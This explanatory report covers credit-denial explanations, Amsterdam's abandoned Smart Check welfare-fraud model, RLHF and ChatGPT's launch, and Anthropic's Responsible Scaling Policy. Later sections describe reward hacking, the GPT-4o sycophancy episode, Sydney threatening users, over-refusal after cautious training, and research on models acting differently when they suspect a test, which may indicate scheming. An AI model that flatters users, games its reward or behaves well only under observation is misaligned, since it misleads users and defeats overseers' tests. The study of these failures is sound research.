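Congress and the courts gave two main purposes for the duty to give reasons: to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes, and to discourage discrimination. Explanation tools can serve the first purpose if lenders use them carefully. Suppose a credit report wrongly lists a missed mortgage payment, which lowers the applicant's score by five points on each of ten related features. Four accurate items, such as a high card balance, lower it by ten points each. A lender that reports the four largest features will not mention the mortgage, even though the mistake took off 50 points in total and the four accurate items only 40. A lender that groups similar features before ranking them, as Upstart does, will list the mortgage first.

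Both notices would list four specific factors that the model used, and the applicant could not tell which method the lender had chosen. The first notice arguably violates the rule against leaving out a principal reason, but someone would have to examine the model to find out.

Showing people the data lets them correct mistakes more directly. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could then find the false missed payment without an explanation tool. The state has also adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

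The tools do much less to reveal discrimination. A reason such as a short employment history looks neutral until someone compares its effects on different groups, as bias audits do for hiring software. An applicant who sees only one notice can't make that comparison. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The courts expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That makes sense for a prejudiced loan officer, who would have to write down the prejudice or lie about it, but a model can learn a proxy from its training data without anyone intending it.

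Finding the features behind racial gaps did little to close them. When Blattner and colleagues tested companies' recommendations to drop a few of these features, fairness did not improve significantly and predictions became significantly worse. Automated methods that took fairness into account while building the model worked better.

Even an applicant who recognizes a proxy can now do less with that knowledge. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover *disparate impact*, in which neutral practices disproportionately harm a protected group. The CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact and was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender can therefore give accurate reasons for every rejection while the CFPB ignores the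 model's effect on different groups.

The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the changes on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage applicants, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under it in 2015.

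## Amsterdam: a welfare-fraud model that was tested and then dropped

In 2023 Amsterdam tried out a machine learning model that picked welfare applications for investigation, and dropped it a few months later because officials could not show that it treated people fairly. The city had chosen a model people could interpret, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. Amsterdam did not restart its model, unlike Essex Police, who switched off a system after a bad result and then restarted it.

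The Netherlands had a poor record with such systems. The national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed child care benefits, and over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. A court in The Hague had found another national system, SyRI, unlawful on human rights grounds in 2020, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated a person's gender, neighborhood, education and parenthood as risk factors.

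The fullest account of what the city did next is a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, available as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back the totals.

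### The model and its definition of fairness

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the screening. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

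The developers used an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. This is close to what Rudin had recommended for high-stakes decisions. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

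They then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model on several measures.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
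| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

Because of that choice, a model could count as fair and still flag blameless non-Dutch applicants more often than blameless Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this data, and 47 percent of the Dutch ones, did warrant investigation. That leaves 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants, with nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 people in each group, which would have been fair by the city's definition, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 38 percent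 chance of being flagged, and a blameless Dutch applicant 28 percent. The labels were also partly subjective, since the city admitted that its staff had to interpret what made an application worth investigating.

### Reweighting the training data

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag noncitizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

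The team also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before automating a task. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

Smart Check's developers knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the model's bias. They used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Suppose that 40 of 100 past cases from Western applicants warranted investigation, compared with 60 of 100 from non-Western applicants. A model trained on these cases learns to treat anything typical of non-Western applicants as a warning sign, even if nationality isn't one of its inputs. The developers can prevent this by changing how much each case counts.

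| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, warranted investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Nationality now predicts nothing in the weighted data, so its stand-ins lose that part of their value to the model.

After the developers reweighted the real data, Western and non-Western applicants had almost equal false positive shares. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct any other bias. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

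Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said of the result, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." This is an official describing a licensing effect. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, likewise presented the model as fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at picking out applications to investigate.

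### Reviewers and welfare recipients

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It later put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

In the fall of 2021, city staff first presented their plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates who advised the city. In March 2022, before the city had found the bias against migrants, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

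The developers could act on the objection to age, so they removed that variable and others and continued the project. *Slimme Check* (2024), published on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on the model's design and use. The council did influence the choice of variables, but this description makes a group that had rejected the project look like a contributor to it. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

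While the tests were going well, the fairness work weakened the council's position, because officials could answer the charge of discrimination and treat the council's other objections as mistrust. But no test result could have answered the complaint about proportionality, and safeguards may not persuade people in the council's position either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI in these decisions.

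Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighborhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also considered it wrong to judge people by data on how others had behaved. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

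### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The applications it flagged were barely more likely than theirs to warrant investigation.

The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also at greater risk, which the city had not checked.

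Openresearch.amsterdam describes a better outcome, in which the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' version is more convincing on performance because it rests on counts of correct and incorrect flags. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a 22 percent gap would mean about 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, chance would produce a 22 percent gap or larger only about one time in 30.

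Accounts also differ on whether the city could properly compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no applications screened by both. If so, some of the change could have come from a different mix of applicants.

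### Why the correction did not last

Nobody has established why the bias reversed, but the training data helps explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the cases in that data warranted investigation, because they involved people the city had already chosen to investigate. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people in the wider welfare population. Raising the threshold for flagging people above 0.56 could have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the difference between demographic groups.

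A plausible explanation for the reversal is that reweighting corrects for the size of the gap in one set of past cases, and the gap among new applicants can be different. Suppose an uncorrected model wrongly flags 18 of 100 non-Dutch applicants and 14 of 100 Dutch ones, and reweighting brings both to 16. If the uncorrected model would have wrongly flagged 15 in each group the next year, the same correction results in 13 non-Dutch and 17 Dutch applicants being wrongly flagged. The gap could shrink because different people apply, or because caseworkers judge their applications differently.

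Random variation may also have contributed to both the original gap and the reversed one. Testing on past applications could not show whether the correction would hold for new ones, which was a good reason to run a pilot. But the city had placed too much confidence in the tests that justified the pilot.

### The decision to stop

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to drop the model because it risked automating unequal treatment and officials had not shown that they needed it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city council agreed the following April.

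The project could go ahead only if the city was certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say "this is not discriminating". An inconclusive result could therefore end the deployment. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory had treated differences that were not statistically significant as acceptable, so similar evidence could allow a deployment there.

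Amsterdam had also said in advance that the pilot was meant to reduce bias and improve detection, which made it difficult to present a model that did neither as a success. The city had listed the model in the register and given its code to reporters, so quietly extending the pilot would have been risky. Groot Wassink told the council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", and that critics would have been right to object. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the decision partly to growing political pressure.

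Amsterdam could stop easily because it had built the model largely in-house and its caseworkers could resume screening. It also lost few leads by dropping Smart Check, whereas British police chiefs had abandoned a fairer match threshold because it gave them fewer leads. It is unclear whether Amsterdam would have given up a biased model that saved €2.4 million a year.

In October 2023, after the pilot but before the decision to drop Smart Check, the city's executive told the local audit office that a ban on algorithms was undesirable and unnecessary (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It argued that a well-designed algorithm could be more objective than a caseworker. The alderman later stopped Smart Check over bias. By that reasoning, a model with better results could have gone ahead, so the decision left the Participation Council's larger objection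 unanswered. The Participation Council no longer exists, because the city council repealed its founding ordinance in 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

### The case for having tried

De Koning described the project as scientific, in that the city would find out whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must. On this view the pilot succeeded, because it exposed the model's faults before the city came to depend on it. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but was still asking what it had learned.

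Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, was less comfortable with the outcome. The city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured, which he called "a bit like no decision". The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

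This is the best argument against treating the refusal as a complete success. A pilot is only worth stopping if the alternative is no worse, and the city had evidence that its existing process was also unfair. But the model had not done better, and it flagged more people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the group had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork. IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

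### How other organizations gave up algorithms

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned. Twenty-four had been abandoned, most by choice of an organization that developed or used them. This is not a typical rate of abandonment, because the researchers picked well-documented cases in which someone had already called for it. They also relied on public sources, so they may have missed private reasons such as financial projections.

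Several of their findings match Amsterdam's experience. Many owners tried to repair an algorithm before dropping it. Early public notice sometimes led owners to abandon a system before it could do harm, and systems were easier to remove when few other processes depended on them. Independent audits were highly effective. Many organizations, for example, cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. A bias audit can therefore help to stop a deployment as well as license one, depending partly on what its readers are prepared to do about a bad result.

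Amsterdam's officials were also unusual in finding most of the bias themselves and acting within months. Government systems that judge people who may not know about them generally took longer to stop than consumer products. When a system's owner refused to cooperate, getting a court or regulator to stop it took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement.

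Johnson and colleagues also found that systems abandoned in one place often stay in use elsewhere. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, the company behind it changed its name and kept selling to other cities. Amsterdam had no outside vendor with a product to resell, which made it easier for the city to stick to its decision to drop the model.

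## Training on human feedback and the release of ChatGPT

Companies hesitated to release chatbots in 2022 because a language model might insult a customer or invent a fact, which would make it embarrassing to sell. No statute, court or city council prohibited their release. Meta ran into this problem with Galactica, a model for scientists whose training data included 48 million papers. The company promoted it as able to summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon showed that it also produced plausible falsehoods, some of them highly offensive. Meta took the public demo down on November 17, 2022, after three days, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts.

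Meta withdrew only the demo, the part that had attracted bad publicity, and the team described this as a pause. In a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and said the models would remain available to researchers. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) noted that anyone could still use the code.

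OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days later. It made up facts too, and OpenAI (2022) admitted in the announcement that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". ChatGPT stayed online and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. By September 2026, OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

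One difference between the two systems was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The method came out of alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. If RLHF made chatbots fit to sell, safety researchers helped start a commercial race that many of them feared.

### How people's rankings become a reward

A newly trained language model predicts what text is likely to come next, so it may respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this in InstructGPT, which the company later called ChatGPT's sibling. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers. The company then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, many of them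 from customers.

The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. Training sets the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts how often people will prefer one to the other:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

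An answer that scores 1 should lose to one that scores 2 about 73 percent of the time, and to one that scores 4 about 95 percent of the time.

In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to raise its scores. Nobody ranked the answers at this stage, so the model could have drifted toward strange ones that happened to score well. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had imitated the contractors. The algorithm tries to maximize the average of

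*r*(answer) − β × log( *p*(answer) / *p*₀(answer) )

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose that a plain answer scores 1.0, a flattering one scores 1.5, and the model starts out flattering people 10 percent of the time. By the first formula, people prefer the flattering answer only 62 percent of the time. If β is 0.5, the model that maximizes the second formula flatters people 23 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, it flatters them 94 percent of the time, so training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost always.

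### From alignment research to a product

OpenAI's researchers first used the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and finished their first language model project with it in 2019. InstructGPT was a project of the company's alignment team. In its best-known result, the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate.

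InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

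In these results, safety is hard to separate from usefulness. A model that follows instructions is less likely to do something its user did not want, and it is also a better product. A company whose customers prefer a model less than a hundredth the size also spends less to run it. OpenAI was already selling GPT-3 to developers, who had built hundreds of applications on such models, so the barrier to commercial release was only partial. It was highest for a chatbot that anyone could use under the company's own name.

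By 2026, some form of training on preferences was a standard part of building general-purpose chatbots. Developers now have AI systems do much of the judging, and they combine this training with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. They rarely disclose how much of a model's behavior comes from each kind of training.

### Why ChatGPT stayed online

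In its launch announcement, OpenAI listed "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" from human feedback among the safety measures for the release. This is good evidence that the training helped the company justify the release. OpenAI also mentioned a content filter and presented ChatGPT as a free research preview whose users would help find its faults.

The comparison with Galactica is weaker evidence. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less than other models because of its scientific training data. She has an interest in this view, but if she is right, ChatGPT's truthfulness does not explain why it stayed online and Galactica did not. Pineau blamed the gap between what people expected and what a research project could do. Meta had offered scientists help with their papers, where an invented reference is a serious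 fault, and had published no guide to responsible use. ChatGPT's users could ask for things that need no references, such as a poem or a recipe.

OpenAI also admitted that it had no source of truth during reinforcement learning, and that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. The method was better at making a chatbot polite than at stopping it from inventing facts, which had been the main complaint about Galactica.

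OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. According to press reporting quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT reached a million in five days. John Schulman, who led its creation, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tested it and "no one really raved about it". OpenAI's staff were not very excited either, because they had already trained the stronger GPT-4.

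### Christiano's defense

Paul Christiano wrote about training on human judgments in 2015, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, and later ran the team that applied it to language models. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. This might fail when people can't tell whether an action will turn out well, or when a model behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. But before 2017, most researchers Christiano spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. A working basic version would give them real failures to study.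 Some more ambitious proposals also build on the method, including *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

In the essay, Christiano also answers the charge that the research brought dangerous AI closer. He argues that the method was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In any case, it seems unwise to him to keep AI badly behaved in order to slow it down, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will keep hating taxes. In his view, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly, leaving less time to study systems that were close to being dangerous.

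In a footnote added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that this work and early language model training at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano did concede one mistake. The harder methods that were supposed to follow needed models about 100 times larger than expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop the basic method and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to smaller models. This weakens the case that the work was needed at that time, though not the case that someone had to do it eventually.

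### Habryka's reply

The sharpest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared. He had argued for two years that the method removed "commercialization bottlenecks", which is a description of the licensing effect. In the comments, he estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback.

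Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but accepted something like it once Habryka explained that it referred to all AI investment, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of that. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because more of the new money would go directly into building general AI and because the race might make regulation harder.

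These figures are for the whole release, while Christiano's "few days" is for one person's work. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, which would make the method's share four weeks or more. Both were guessing when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Its later growth in users makes the larger estimates easier to believe, but some of those users would have come anyway when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

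Others in the discussion disagreed about what had impressed people. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, thought the free and convenient chat window was the main reason, and that a model trained with cruder methods would have excited journalists and investors about as much. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, had tried to hold conversations with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and found ChatGPT clearly better.

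OpenAI had trained that older model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, against a reward model. One commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. This supports Christiano's view that imitation worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning. However, the imitation also relied on human ratings, so the comparison only shows how little reinforcement learning added. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions.

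A company worried about embarrassment may need to judge a chatbot by its worst answers rather than its average quality. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users. Habryka, relying on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, believed it had been trained without the full human-feedback method, and called it "economically unviable". Gwern added that ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how a model will behave when people deliberately provoke it. Another participant thought human feedback improved good answers only modestly but helped more in avoiding bad ones, which matters more when a company decides whether to release a product.

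It was never certain how Sydney had been trained, though, and a reply in the thread argued that Microsoft had done it badly, since even older models trained without reinforcement learning repeated themselves less. Microsoft kept the chatbot online and shortened its conversations. Three months after Meta had given up on Galactica, Microsoft was willing to accept a great deal of embarrassment to keep competing.

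### Who else would have done it

Christiano thought RLHF was bound to happen "sooner or later" and gave Schulman as an example of someone who would have done it anyway. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if Christiano had warned him that it would remove a commercial obstacle.

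Schulman's account fits parts of both stories. He told Manke that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" after colleagues had used the method to train language models to write summaries, around the time OpenAI finished training GPT-3. The earlier alignment work attracted him, but so did the prospect of much better models, which OpenAI would have built regardless.

Habryka also said that no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own version by the time of ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. This overlooks DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's authors, had started OpenAI's language model team before moving to DeepMind. All the early examples therefore trace back to the same small group of people, so they cannot show how soon anyone else would have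 had the idea.

Companies had a strong incentive to look for this method, and its ingredients were public. Another group would probably have trained chatbots on human ratings within a few years, perhaps sooner once larger models made the benefits obvious. That delay would have been longer than the days or weeks Christiano and Habryka estimated, but imitation learning could have filled much of the gap.

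The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that human feedback played a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch by making it far more polite, and so helped start a race toward artificial superintelligence. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the destructive power such systems would give anyone, including people who control them perfectly. In this view, better alignment makes each new system acceptable to customers and governments, while armies and criminals can adapt the same techniques for their own purposes. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, but desperately hopes to be wrong.

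Nielsen's argument could still hold if one technique saved only a few weeks, because every later technique could save time too. But it relies on companies being unable or unwilling to sell badly aligned systems. Microsoft's handling of Sydney suggests that they may tolerate more bad behavior than Nielsen assumes, in which case alignment work speeds them up less.

### Training models to please

Critics also argue that human feedback hides problems, because people can only reward what looks good to them. As a mild example, ChatGPT's launch announcement said that the model's answers were often too long, partly because trainers preferred answers that looked more comprehensive. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in remarks quoted by Willison (2024). He added that developers cannot run the process for long before the model learns to game the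 scores.

Christiano agreed that the method produces models that avoid doing things that look bad, and that some bad things look fine. But he argued that researchers could still train models without it, and that companies that lacked it would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. He thought the objection was too optimistic in assuming that superficial problems force people to look for deep solutions.

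A much larger example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed even their bad ideas, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and people in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

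The people who approved the release missed the problem because they relied on the same kind of evidence that had caused it. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, both in training and in a trial. Once the update was public, users noticed the fault almost at once and OpenAI restored the previous version, as Christiano's argument for learning from real failures would predict. A subtler bias might have lasted much longer. Hundreds of millions of people kept using ChatGPT after the reversal.

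Models may also try to please the researchers who test them. Some behave better when they appear to be under observation. Many researchers interpret this as *scheming*, in which the model hides its real goals so that nobody will train them away. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models sometimes misbehave in experiments because they recognize a safety researcher and produce the interesting result that the researcher seems to want.

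To test this, Baek and colleagues told several models that their users were real. The models still judged between 15 and 55 percent of the conversations to be tests, more often when the text read as if an AI researcher had written it. A model hiding bad goals should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so misbehavior under these conditions is some evidence against scheming. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated schemer might misbehave anyway if it doubted the clues that it was being tested.

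They also compared the internal activity of one fairly small model when it had been told that its conversations could be used for training and when it had been told that they were private. Activity associated with how someone would rate its answers was 75 percent higher in the first case, while activity associated with getting caught was only 7 percent higher. In a separate experiment, training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. But the researchers could not reliably distinguish sycophancy from scheming with these methods, and the experiments did not establish that human feedback had caused either. Both explanations are a problem for a company that bases a release on test results, because the model's behavior depends on whether it thinks someone is testing it.

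## Anthropic's Mythos-class models: from restricted access to public release

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, no AI company had published a rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class with filters.

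### A policy that tied release to safeguards

In a review of how the policy had worked, Anthropic (2026) explains that it consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help people make dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required set in place. Anthropic had thus imposed a conditional prohibition on itself. It hoped that staff would treat safeguards as launch requirements and build them faster, so it wanted safety work to license deployment.

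Anthropic first applied the stricter level, ASL-3, to a release when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company has found it hard to tell whether its models pass the threshold for biological weapons. The models do well on most quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but slower laboratory studies have been ambiguous. When the evidence is this unclear, it has applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These include filters that block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology, which Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters.

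Anthropic could also change its own conditions. On May 14, 2025, days before launching Opus 4, it amended a footnote to narrow the set of attackers its ASL-3 security measures had to stop, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended this to all sophisticated insiders. The change may have been realistic, since a skilled employee is very hard to stop, but it made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

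### Version 3.0 drops the pause

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold in its policy. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. On February 10 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause and replaced the threshold with a more distant one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

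Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought that some of the security it would eventually need was impossible without government help, and that the US government had little interest in safety rules. The company could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to reach, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

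The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under many of the recommendations, developers would make a strong argument, called a safety case, that a system will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

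In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that their reaction to the new policy was rather negative at first but became more favorable. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, they argue, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation, while a pause would have signaled to governments that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and note that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

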